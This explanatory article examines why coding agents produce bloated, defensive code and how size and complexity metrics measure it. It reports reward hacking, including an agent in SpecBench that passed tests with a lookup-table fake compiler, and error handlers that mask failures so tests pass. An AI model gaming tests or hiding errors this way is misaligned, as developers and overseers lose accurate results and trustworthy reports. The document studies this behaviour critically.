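# Why autonomous coding agents accumulate bloated defensive code, and whether size budgets help

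## How a coding agent works and what counts as bloated defensive code

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools, over many steps, until it judges a task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A programmer describes a bug or a feature, and the agent changes the codebase to address it, often working for a long time without supervision. The usual check on the result is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what the programmer expects.

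Programmers who use these agents often complain that the code that passes contains checks for conditions that cannot arise, error handlers that suppress errors, the same helper copied into several files, and new fixes stacked on old ones. Much of this is bloat, meaning code that someone could remove or merge without losing any required behaviour. Some of it is defensive code, which guards against bad input or failure with checks, exception handlers and default values. The two only partly overlap, since a duplicated date parser is bloat with no defensive purpose, and a check on the size of an uploaded file is defensive code that the program needs.

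The complaint therefore combines three claims: agents write more code than a task needs, the extra code is specifically defensive, and it makes later work harder. Any of these could be true without the others.

### One round of the loop

An agent has two parts, a model and a surrounding program called the harness, which passes text to the model and carries out the model's requests. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a session that begins with a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failing tests. The model then requests and reads the source file and the test file. It edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it replies with a short message that contains no tool request, so the harness ends the session.

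Codex follows the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the harness appends the output of each tool call to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model works from a transcript of everything it has tried. A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and when the transcript grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session ends when the model itself judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Nobody outside the loop has to agree that the work is done. An operator can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but Anthropic's development kit sets neither cap by default.

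The agent uses test output to decide on its next edit, and the natural place to stop is when the tests pass. No step in the cycle itself checks whether an edit fixed the cause of a failure or only removed the symptom.

### Tests as feedback and as reward

A coding agent can run visible tests while it works. The grader runs hidden tests, which the agent cannot access, only on the finished code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of test in 30 programming tasks. In the database engine task, the visible tests try SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, and the hidden tests combine them in single queries. The specification requires these combinations, so a sound implementation should pass both sets of tests. Agents almost always scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

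Zhao and colleagues treat that gap as a measure of cheating, but probably not all of it is cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses a similar split on competitive-programming problems, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating. An agent may have got the harder case wrong.

Graders also have to protect hidden tests from the agent's edits. The harness in *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding model, discards any changes the agent made to the test files, installs its own versions and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the repair and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark that sets a series of tasks on one codebase, most graders also re-test behaviour from earlier steps, and on ordinary feature work a single failed check reduces the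 score for a step to zero. All these tests only run the code and compare results, so a function with four needless guards gets the same mark as one with none.

Developers use test results to train models as well as to grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team builds such a check. The team takes a change that a GitHub project has already merged, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the code to its broken state. A script runs the tests on the agent's code, and the team keeps the script only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. The reward is either pass or fail. *CodeMidas* (2026) also trains on test results alone, without a second model to judge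 the code.

A wrong solution that passes the tests receives the full reward under this scheme, so training reinforces it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including wrong turns. It therefore also reinforces a pointless guard written on the way to a passing test. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy called this method, training on automatically checkable rewards, the major new stage in building language models that year.

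Proxy gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means improving a measured stand-in for a goal without getting closer to the goal itself. Coding agents can do this because tests only stand in for what a developer wants. One agent in SpecBench, for example, produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs.

### A database query that returns zero

Most defensive code is far less brazen than a fake compiler. Take a function that looks up a price in a shop's database:

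```python
def get_price(connection, item_id):
    try:
        rows = connection.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return rows[0].price
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Price lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

When something goes wrong inside the `try` block, Python raises an exception, an error signal that travels up through the calling functions until one of them handles it or the program stops. Here the `except` block catches every exception before it reaches the calling functions, writes a line to the log and returns 0.

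The code that called this function, perhaps to add up a customer's basket, now has a 0 and no indication of what it means. The item may be free, it may not exist, or the connection may have dropped for a second. The table may also have a different name, in which case the query has never worked. The log contains some record of the problem, but the calling code does not read the log, so the shop gives the item away.

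Suppose the table name is the problem. Without the handler, an end-to-end test that places an order crashes at the price lookup. With the handler, the order goes through, and a test that looks only for a confirmation passes. A test that compared the price with the expected 19.99 would still fail. So the handler helps the agent pass only tests that check whether the program finishes and ignore the values it produces. How much that matters depends on the test suite.

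The invented zero can also lead the agent to add more code. Suppose a later test fails because an invoice has a total of zero, and the agent adds a rule that replaces zero totals with the customer's previous total. The code now has two guards that work around a misspelt table name, which the agent still hasn't corrected.

This is error masking, defensive code that hides a failure instead of reporting or repairing it. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a checklist for inspecting AI-generated code, gives a more blatant example, a function that tries to save data and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save worked. The checklist also covers functions that return an empty value both when nothing exists and when the lookup failed, and programs that hit an error at startup and carry on. Parris labels the "ok" function as typical of AI and pairs it with a "human-typical" version, but these are illustrations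 and don't show how often AI or humans write such code.

A version of the price lookup that fails early looks like this:

```python
def get_price(connection, item_id):
    rows = connection.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    if not rows:
        raise LookupError(f"No item with id {item_id}")
    return rows[0].price
```

A dropped connection or a wrong table name now produces the database's own error, a missing item produces an error that includes the item's number, and 0 means the price is 0. The misspelt name breaks the first test that runs the function, while the mistake is still easy to fix. This version is still defensive code because it also contains a check, but it is two lines shorter.

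Customers should not see a raw error message, so code further up has to catch the exception. The function that handles the web request is a good place to do this because it can show an error page or let the customer try again. A review rule in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, likewise calls for handling expected failures at the correct layer and not swallowing unexpected ones.

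### Which guards are worth having

Leaving out guards also causes bugs. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a bug report, includes missing checks for absent values, unhandled exceptions and silently swallowed exceptions in its classification of bugs. An agent that deleted every exception handler would stop exceptions from being swallowed but leave some unhandled.

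A guard is warranted when the failure it checks for can occur at that point and the code there can handle it correctly.

Data from outside the program easily meets that standard. Users mistype dates, other companies' servers send malformed replies, and the code that receives this data can respond correctly by refusing it. O'Reilly's *Appendix E. Validation* describes validation as an operation testing its inputs against certain criteria and exiting with an error if they do not match. Functions deeper inside the program can then rely on that check and need not repeat it.

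Network calls fail too, often only for a moment, and retrying is frequently the right response. But Parris's checklist flags retries on operations that write data without a safeguard against repetition. If a shop sends a payment request, loses the reply and sends the request again, it may charge the customer twice.

A check that an object exists is bloated defensive code when it comes one line after the code that created the object. The check can never fail, but the reader still has to work out why it is there. Fallback values for settings that a program cannot run without are worse. In an October 2025 Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage, a programmer who writes data-loading scripts complained that models look up a required setting cautiously, then print a message and return False when it is missing. A direct lookup would stop the script at that line and name the missing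 setting.

Invented defaults such as the price of 0 respond to a real failure, since database connections do drop. But `get_price` cannot retrieve the price when the database does not respond, so any number it returns instead is correct only by luck.

The same error handler can be right in one program and wrong in another. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion argued over a program that processes a set of files and skips those that raise errors. Skipping is correct for a backup from a dying disk, since one unreadable file should not prevent the rest from being copied. One commenter proposed that the code for a single file raise the error and the loop that calls it catch it and move on to the next file, but said that an error caused by a bug in the program should still stop everything.

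The code in view may not contain enough information to apply the test. Whether a value can be missing may depend on a function in another file or an agreement with another team, and an agent that has read three files out of three hundred knows less about these than the project's maintainer. The answer also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Medical or aerospace software may justify checks that would be clutter in a one-off script. Parris concedes that some of the behaviour the checklist flags is intentional.

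Deleting a check for an impossible condition doesn't change the program's behaviour, but deleting the handler around the price query makes the program stop on errors it used to continue past. That is an improvement, though it may make a passing test fail. Under a size budget, an enforced upper limit on lines of code, both deletions count only as lines saved.

### Karpathy's remark about exceptions

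Karpathy (2025) wrote on X on 9 October that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case", meaning that they habitually write exception handlers. He suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause, but that claim needs separate evidence. He then posted a function that divides one number by another with absurd precautions. Some Hacker News readers took it for real model output and began to debug it, and Karpathy replied in the thread that the code was a joke and an exaggeration.

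Karpathy made a more concrete complaint in the Patel interview, from the same month. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small ChatGPT-like model, and had found coding models of little help. He told Patel that they were "way too over-defensive" and kept adding try-catch statements to code that rested on assumptions he had made deliberately.

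These are one practitioner's observations of models from autumn 2025. Karpathy reported no counts and no comparison between models, and he described nanochat as an unusual codebase. Users in the Hacker News discussion disagreed about which models had the habit, and one reported fighting it constantly in Claude but never seeing it in GPT-5. Yet OpenAI's suggested prompt for a later model, GPT-5.3 Codex, forbids broad try/catch blocks, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI probably wrote this rule because someone there had seen the problem, but the rule doesn't show how common the problem is.

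## How to measure size, complexity, duplication and churn

Karpathy gave no counts with his complaint, but an operator needs them to tell whether an agent is inflating a codebase. Most of the available measures are decades older than coding agents, because human teams also write code that grows and becomes tangled. Each measure detects only some kinds of bloat.

### Lines of code and Lehman's laws

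Tools that count lines of code usually skip blank lines and comments. The count is easy to compute, but it depends on layout. Spreading one function call over five lines adds four lines to the count without changing what the code does. The count also gives every line the same weight, so the two-line difference between the versions of the price lookup doesn't show which one gives stock away.

Meir Lehman was at IBM in the late 1960s when he began studying how programs grow, using release records of the OS/360 operating system. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman, Ramil and colleagues measure size in modules, the separate units that make up a program. They prefer modules to lines of code because a module has some functional unity, which a line lacks.

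Lehman condensed the regularities into "laws", two of which matter here. Under the law of continuing growth, maintainers must keep adding functions to a program to keep its users satisfied. Under the law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex as it evolves unless someone works to prevent it. Both laws apply to programs that serve a real-world activity, where requirements keep changing.

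Lehman and colleagues compared the laws with the history of Fastwire, a financial transaction system that grew from 977 modules to 2,699 over 21 releases. This fits the law of continuing growth, though one commercial system cannot establish a law. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) describes the laws' validity as disputed, with most apparent counterexamples in open-source software. It also says that Lehman's "complexity" was close to what programmers now call architectural complexity, meaning disorder in the structure of the whole system. Counting decision points measures only part of that disorder.

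The laws are useful for judging agents, even as rough expectations. A codebase normally gains lines as it gains features, whoever writes it, and human code also becomes more complex when nobody tidies it.

### Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity (CC) in 1976, and it is still the most widely used complexity measure, according to *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026). To compute it, draw a function as a flow chart with N boxes and E arrows. Then

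CC = E − N + 2

In ordinary code, cyclomatic complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. A function with no branches scores 1, and every `if` or loop adds 1.

Radon, a popular analysis tool for Python, also counts each `except` clause as a decision. Both versions of the price lookup therefore score 2, one because of its error handler and the other because it checks that the item exists. Some error masking doesn't raise the score. For example, `settings.get("database", "")` returns an empty string when the setting is missing, but Radon counts no decision in it.

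CC is also a loose guide to how hard code is to read. *The cross cyclomatic complexity* (2020) compares two Java methods that both score 4, although the one that sums prime numbers is clearly harder to follow. A long `switch` statement, which picks one of many simple cases, can score very high and still be easy to understand.

Cognitive complexity, which Ann Campbell developed at the software company SonarSource, is meant to fix this. In simplified form, the rule is

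cognitive complexity = sum of (1 + nesting depth) over all branches, loops and error handlers

with a whole `switch` counting as one branch. Three `if` statements in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Three `if` statements nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both arrangements have a CC of 4.

This works well for deep nesting, but many needless guards aren't nested. A function that opens with six checks for impossible conditions scores 6 for them, the same as it would for six necessary checks. The two price lookups tie again, at 1 each.

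### Erosion and how to lower it by splitting a function

A codebase has thousands of functions, and an average over them can hide one monster. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, therefore measure how much of the complexity sits in large, tangled functions. They first give each function a complexity mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

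SLOC is the function's number of source lines. The square root lets size count without letting it dominate. Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon's bands. Suppose a small program has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

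Only C exceeds the cutoff, so erosion is 120 ÷ 166, or 0.72. Suppose someone then splits C into three 36-line functions with CCs of 5, 5 and 4. Their masses are 30, 30 and 24. No function has a CC above 10 any more, so erosion falls to 0.

Splitting C into three functions leaves the total at 11 decisions (4 + 4 + 3), but the program grows from 141 lines to 149 because the new functions need headers and calls. Erosion is 0 after the split, whether or not the code has improved. The split is good refactoring if C did three separate jobs, but if somebody cut it at arbitrary points and now passes nine variables between the parts, the code is harder to follow than before.

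The cutoff also lets a small change in the code cause a large change in erosion. Removing two of C's decisions brings its CC to 10, and erosion again drops from 0.72 to 0.

Because erosion is a share of total mass, extra code can lower it too. Pasting ten copies of function A into the original program raises total mass by 160 and lowers erosion to 120 ÷ 326, or 0.37, even though the program now has 160 unneeded lines.

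### Duplicated lines and verbosity

A duplication count would catch those copies. The usual formula is

duplication = lines that belong to a copied block ÷ all lines

If the detector counts the original along with its copies, 176 of the 301 lines are duplicates, or 58%.

Duplication detectors differ in what they count as a copy. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a report from the code-analytics company GitClear, counts identical lines that a programmer adds to several files or functions in a single commit (one saved set of changes). This misses a helper that an agent pastes in two separate commits. Orlanski and colleagues look for structural copies anywhere in the codebase. Neither method is likely to detect two date parsers that do the same job in different ways, which is what an agent produces when it hasn't found the existing one.

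Orlanski and colleagues combine duplication with a search for wasteful patterns:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or copied ÷ all lines

The search uses 137 rules drawn from observed verbose code, best practices and anti-patterns that people commonly cite on social media. A line that is both flagged and copied counts once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 50 copied lines, and 10 of those lines are both, its verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10) ÷ 200, or 0.35.

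One of their examples of verbose code checks whether a list of search matches is empty before adding the matches to a larger list. The check is defensive, and it is also bloat because adding an empty list changes nothing. But verbosity also counts variables used only once and blocks of copied text, so a high score doesn't show that the extra code is defensive.

A high score may not indicate a fault. The transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, scores 0.45, slightly above the average for the agents in the benchmark. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this to its separate implementation for each family of models. This lets a programmer change one model without risking the others, so maintainers may reasonably prefer it. A low score can also miss waste, because a rule list only covers waste that somebody has already described, and an agent can learn to write waste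 that no rule matches.

### Density of error masking

Testing the claim about defensive code needs a direct count. Error-masking density has no settled definition, but a workable one is

density = error-masking constructs ÷ thousands of lines of code

The defensive constructs would include catch-all exception handlers that let the program continue, invented return values, and defaults for required settings. A pattern search can find many of these.

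Suppose a search of 10,000 lines finds 40 exception handlers, 12 of which hide the error. The density of error-hiding handlers is 1.2 per thousand lines. If an agent then doubles the codebase without adding or removing a handler, the density halves to 0.6, even though all 12 are still there. The raw count (12) and the share of handlers that hide errors (30%) stay the same, so it makes sense to report them as well.

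A pattern search can't determine whether a handler is warranted, because that depends on the surrounding program. Someone has to judge a sample of the hits, and two reviewers may disagree. Tests can help with the worst cases. For example, a test can disconnect the database and check whether the program reports a failure. SlopCodeBench includes a category of hidden tests for behaviour on failure, though these cover only the failures that the test writers thought of.

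### Churn as a predictor of defects

Everything so far measures a snapshot of the code. Churn measures its history, which version-control systems record automatically. The most influential result comes from Microsoft, where in 2005 Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack. The code had about 45 million lines and compiled into 2,465 binaries, the program files that a computer runs. For each binary they calculated eight ratios, including

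- lines added or changed ÷ total lines
- lines deleted ÷ total lines
- files changed ÷ total files
- lines added or changed ÷ lines deleted

Nagappan and Ball then tried to predict defects per thousand lines. Absolute measures, such as total size and the raw number of changed lines, explained about 5% of the variation between binaries, while the eight ratios explained 81%. When they fitted the model to two thirds of the binaries and applied it to the rest, the predicted and actual defect densities had a correlation of 0.89.

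Some of that gap may be an artefact, because defect density and two of the best-performing ratios are all divided by total lines, and a shared denominator can make two quantities rise and fall together. The study also covers only Windows, a very large system written by people. It is good evidence that heavy rework and defects went together there, but weaker evidence about a 5,000-line program written by an agent.

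The fourth ratio helps distinguish an agent's new features from its rework. An agent that adds or changes 900 lines and deletes 30 has a ratio of 30 and is probably building something new. One that adds or changes 900 and deletes 800 has a ratio of about 1.1 and is mostly replacing code.

Harding and Kloster use a narrower definition of churn:

churn = lines reverted or substantially revised within two weeks ÷ lines changed

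Nagappan and Ball count a new feature that nobody touches again as churn, but Harding and Kloster don't, so percentages from the two sources are not comparable. Harding and Kloster's two-week definition is closer to what an operator wants to know about an agent, which is how much of its work didn't last.

Both versions depend on what reaches version control. Nagappan and Ball note that edits made between two check-ins aren't counted. An agent may rewrite a function fifteen times before its first commit, and churn would miss those rewrites. Low churn can also be a bad sign. The handler that returns a price of 0 may go unchanged for years because it never produces an error that would lead someone to it. And when an agent deletes last week's bloat, churn rises even though the code has improved.

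The timing of changes may predict defects better than their volume. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, a later study of Windows Vista, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues found that repeated changes to a component within a short period predicted defects better than churn or complexity did. An agent that stacks one fix on another would produce such a burst, as long as it commits each attempt.

### Do complexity measures only track size?

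Longer code has room for more decisions, so a complexity score may largely repeat the line count. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) tested this in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, using 174 classes (bundles of data and the functions that work on it) from a telecommunications system. The total cyclomatic complexity of a class's functions had a correlation of 0.88 with the class's lines of code.

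The total had no statistically significant effect on faults once El Emam and colleagues added class size to the model. Before that, an increase of one standard deviation in the total multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. Adding class size lowered the figure to 0.80. The other measures that had seemed to predict faults lost their effect too.

*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports a similar result for one mature library. The library had about one decision for every four executable lines, a ratio so consistent that the paper calls the two counts "almost interchangeable". The paper bases this on a fitted line forced through zero, which tends to make the fit look better than it is, but the relationship is clearly strong.

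Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objects to treating size as a confounder, because a confounder must causally precede what it distorts. When an agent adds a guard, the same edit makes the function longer and more complex, so holding length constant would remove part of the effect being studied.

Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, re-examined the question with newer statistical methods on 23 systems. Class size consistently accounted for the link with defects for only one of seven measures, the number of other classes a class depends on. Results for the other six varied by system, and Tahir and colleagues advise teams to test their own data. *The cross cyclomatic complexity* cites research that found no strong linear relationship between CC and length in individual Java methods. That may be because a class's total CC rises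 with every function added, while a single function can be long but simple.

El Emam and colleagues studied faults and made no claim about how much effort it takes to change the code, which is what people usually have in mind when they complain about bloat. The dispute continues, and *Rethinking Complexity Metrics* still treats a correlation that controls for size as the gold standard.

The objection has some force against erosion too. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several measures predicted the cost of an agent's next step on a problem. Lines of code had a correlation of 0.50 with that cost, and erosion had 0.17. Lines of code also had the stronger link with the next step's pass rate, though both links were weak. Part of the link with cost probably arises because an agent has more to read in a larger codebase. Even so, lines of code are the better measure for forecasting cost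 alone, while erosion is useful for finding which functions have absorbed the complexity.

### Which measures to read together

An operator should track total lines, total decisions, erosion, verbosity, the number of error-masking constructs and two-week churn, and compare how they change. Total decisions are needed because splitting functions can lower erosion without removing any decisions. Splitting reduced the program's erosion from 0.72 to 0, but the program still had 19 decisions.

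| Change in the measures | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion falls, total decisions stay the same, lines rise slightly | Someone split a large function | Whether each part does a separate job |
| Verbosity rises, erosion stays flat or falls | The agent is copying code | Whether the copies should share one function |
| Lines fall, error-masking count rises | Silent defaults have replaced checks | What the program does when a dependency fails |
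| Lines fall, churn rises | Someone is cleaning up | Whether hidden tests still pass |
| Lines rise, everything else stays flat | New features, or bloat that no rule covers | Whether a shorter program does the same job |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose an agent takes a program from 2,000 lines to 3,000 while adding five features. The features needed some of the extra 1,000 lines, but the total doesn't show how many. Dividing lines by features doesn't help much, because a currency converter and a new button each count as one feature.

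Growth in code size indicates bloat only when behaviour is held constant. If two agents build the same five features and pass the same hidden tests, one in 2,400 lines and the other in 3,000, the longer program probably contains bloat. An operator with only one program can delete code and rerun the tests to see which code the program doesn't need. Both methods depend on tests that cover failures as well as successes. Otherwise the shorter program may lack guards it needs, and the deletions may remove a check that no test triggers.

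## Whether agents inflate the codebases they work on

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to compare agent and human code that behaves the same way. A benchmark can give every agent the same features to build, but it rarely includes human solutions. Field studies have plenty of human code, written for different tasks from the ones agents work on. The evidence on bloat therefore comes from several imperfect comparisons.

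### Agents extending their own programs

The current version of SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, which Orlanski and colleagues wrote by hand and divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. (An earlier version had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.) The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later one, without access to the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must accept and produce, so the agent decides how to organise the code. They include a few examples, but the agent sees none of the tests.

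One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third and fourth add new kinds of search and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rework that logic at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the problems, always in Python, with a prompt that asked only for a program meeting the specification. Erosion, the share of complexity in highly complex functions, rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of copied or wasteful lines, rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. A program usually gains more of these functions as it grows, but growth alone need not raise erosion.

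The worst cases are obviously bad code. In one problem, the main function that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the last version, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with two nearly identical branches for the two ways of typing it, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. A single helper function could have replaced all fourteen branches.

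Erosion and verbosity varied considerably between models. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 averaged 0.49 for erosion and 0.32 for verbosity, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.76 and 0.51. Both models worked from the same specifications, so a difference in requested features can't explain the gap. GPT 5.5 also passed more of the tests, so its code wasn't tidier because it left features out.

Even so, GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, the best result of any model, and no model completed a whole problem without a failure. Most of the measured programs were therefore partly broken. Some of their excess code may be left over from failed attempts at a feature, and a programmer who struggled with the same problem might leave similar code behind.

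### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same two measures for 473 open-source Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. They also sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history to see how the measures changed over time.

| | Verbosity, human | Verbosity, agents | Erosion, human | Erosion, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
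| Growth per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Share of histories in which it rose | 68% | 75.5% | 53% | 77% |

The difference in levels is large, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. It doesn't seem to come from choosing unusually polished projects, because hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, about the same as the most popular projects.

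The growth rates are much harder to compare. In one step, an agent adds a whole new set of features to a small program, while a step for a human repository is the interval between two sampled commits, in a project that may have two million lines, where even a month of bad code barely changes the ratio. So the finding that agents' verbosity grows more than six times as fast is weak evidence of how agents and people would compare on equal work. A better test would have programmers attempt the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

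Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human histories, not far below the agents' 75.5%. This is roughly what Lehman's law of increasing complexity predicts. The agents differ from humans more in how verbose their code is than in how often its verbosity rises.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the repositories changed as AI assistance spread. In the 321 with enough commits to compare the periods before and after January 2024, the median repository's verbosity rose by only 0.002 and its erosion by only 0.014. Nobody knows how much of the later code came from agents, but ordinary maintained projects had not come to resemble the benchmark programs.

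### Copied code and added guards

In SlopCodeBench, one part of the verbosity measure, structural duplication, grew by 96% as the agents worked, while the other, the density of lines that matched a wasteful pattern, grew by 0.3%. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence that agents copy code than that they add needless guards.

In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski traces an example from the earlier version of the benchmark. Opus 4.5 built a logic circuit simulator in a single file, which grew from 627 lines to 5,204 over eight checkpoints. The fourth checkpoint required the program to handle a third value, X, alongside 0 and 1. The agent copied its 65-line function for reading numbers into a 75-line version that accepted X, and copied its 150-line class for evaluating circuits into a 193-line variant. Both number-reading functions then stayed unchanged to the end, while the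 agent added more than 4,500 lines elsewhere.

Orlanski estimates that one function with a switch for X would have saved more than 60 lines. Those extra lines are bloat, because the merged function would do everything the two copies do. But the two pairs of copies account for only a few hundred of the added lines, and the new features needed many of the rest.

Agents can keep adding guards even if the density of wasteful patterns stays flat. If a program grows to eight times its size at the same density, it has eight times as many flagged lines. Orlanski and colleagues don't report how many of those lines are guards.

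The benchmark may also be a poor way to study error masking. An agent that can't see the tests has no failing test to silence, so it mostly lacks the incentive shown in the price lookup example.

### Output at firms that adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of about 300 million events at 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The companies are customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The companies adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at adopting companies with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all companies, provided the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

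After companies adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before merging). The companies' task-tracking software showed no significant rise in the number of tasks they finished, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer, to check whether tasks had become bigger, and found no change.

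If lines added rose by 30% and finished tasks by at most 12%, then lines added per finished task rose by at least 16% (1.30 ÷ 1.12). Bloat would produce this increase, but so would other kinds of waste. The extra lines could belong to changes still waiting for review or changes the company abandoned. Lines added also include lines that replace older ones, so the codebases may have grown by less than 30%.

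Engineers with agents mostly submitted more changes of about the usual length, which suggests that bloat is not the main explanation for the extra code. The 30% increase in lines was spread across 23% more pull requests, so each had only about 6% more lines on average. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, also reports no significant change in pull-request size.

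According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to 25%. The submitted code may have been worse, but review standards may also have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about new approval rules that followed outages caused by AI-generated code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar drop-off among GitHub developers, whose software releases rose by about 30%, far less than their coding activity. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not. Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code in the same study rose by 741% with conversational assistants, the generation of tools before autonomous agents. Estimates of the extra code range from a third more to eight times as much. They differ partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone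 at a company, including employees who never use the tools.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Coding effort stayed stable among the developers whose repositories adopted agents, which seems at first to contradict the evidence above. They tested slightly more, and the one large change was that their pull-request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

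Awan asked whether people slack off when an agent works beside them, so the result concerns the developers' own habits. An agent can add thousands of lines to a repository while a developer writes as much code as before. The finding is still evidence against the idea that agents make the developers who work with them careless.

Awan's control group also matters for interpreting other studies. Reviews became faster and less detailed after agents arrived, both in repositories with agents and in those without them. A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have made agents appear to be the cause.

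### Size and complexity in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. According to the summary in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), adoption in 807 repositories brought a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. Because the study had a control group, it is some of the better evidence that AI tools make real codebases more complex.

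*Speed at the Cost of Quality* also breaks down by category the warnings that SonarQube, a code checker, produced for the projects that adopted Cursor. New warnings became more frequent in 16 of 20 categories. Complexity warnings rose from 7.59 to 22.92 per repository per month, and warnings about leftovers such as unused variables and commented-out code also increased sharply. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares the same projects before and after adoption, with no control group. It also counts warnings per month, so a team that writes three times as much code of the same quality would get three times as many warnings.

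Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests from five agents with human ones from a shared set of repositories, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. The median human pull request changed 52 lines. The medians for four of the agents were somewhat higher:

| Author | Median lines changed |
|---|---|
| Human | 52 |
| Devin | 61 |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 |
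| Cursor | 96 |
| Claude Code | 495 |

Claude Code's code was also the most deeply nested, with a median depth of 4 levels against 3 for every other group. But only 459 of the 37,623 pull requests Kraishan studied came from Claude Code, and nobody assigned the agents comparable tasks. Developers may have given Claude Code whole features and used Codex for small repairs. For the other four agents, the difference from human changes is small enough that a different mix of tasks could explain it.

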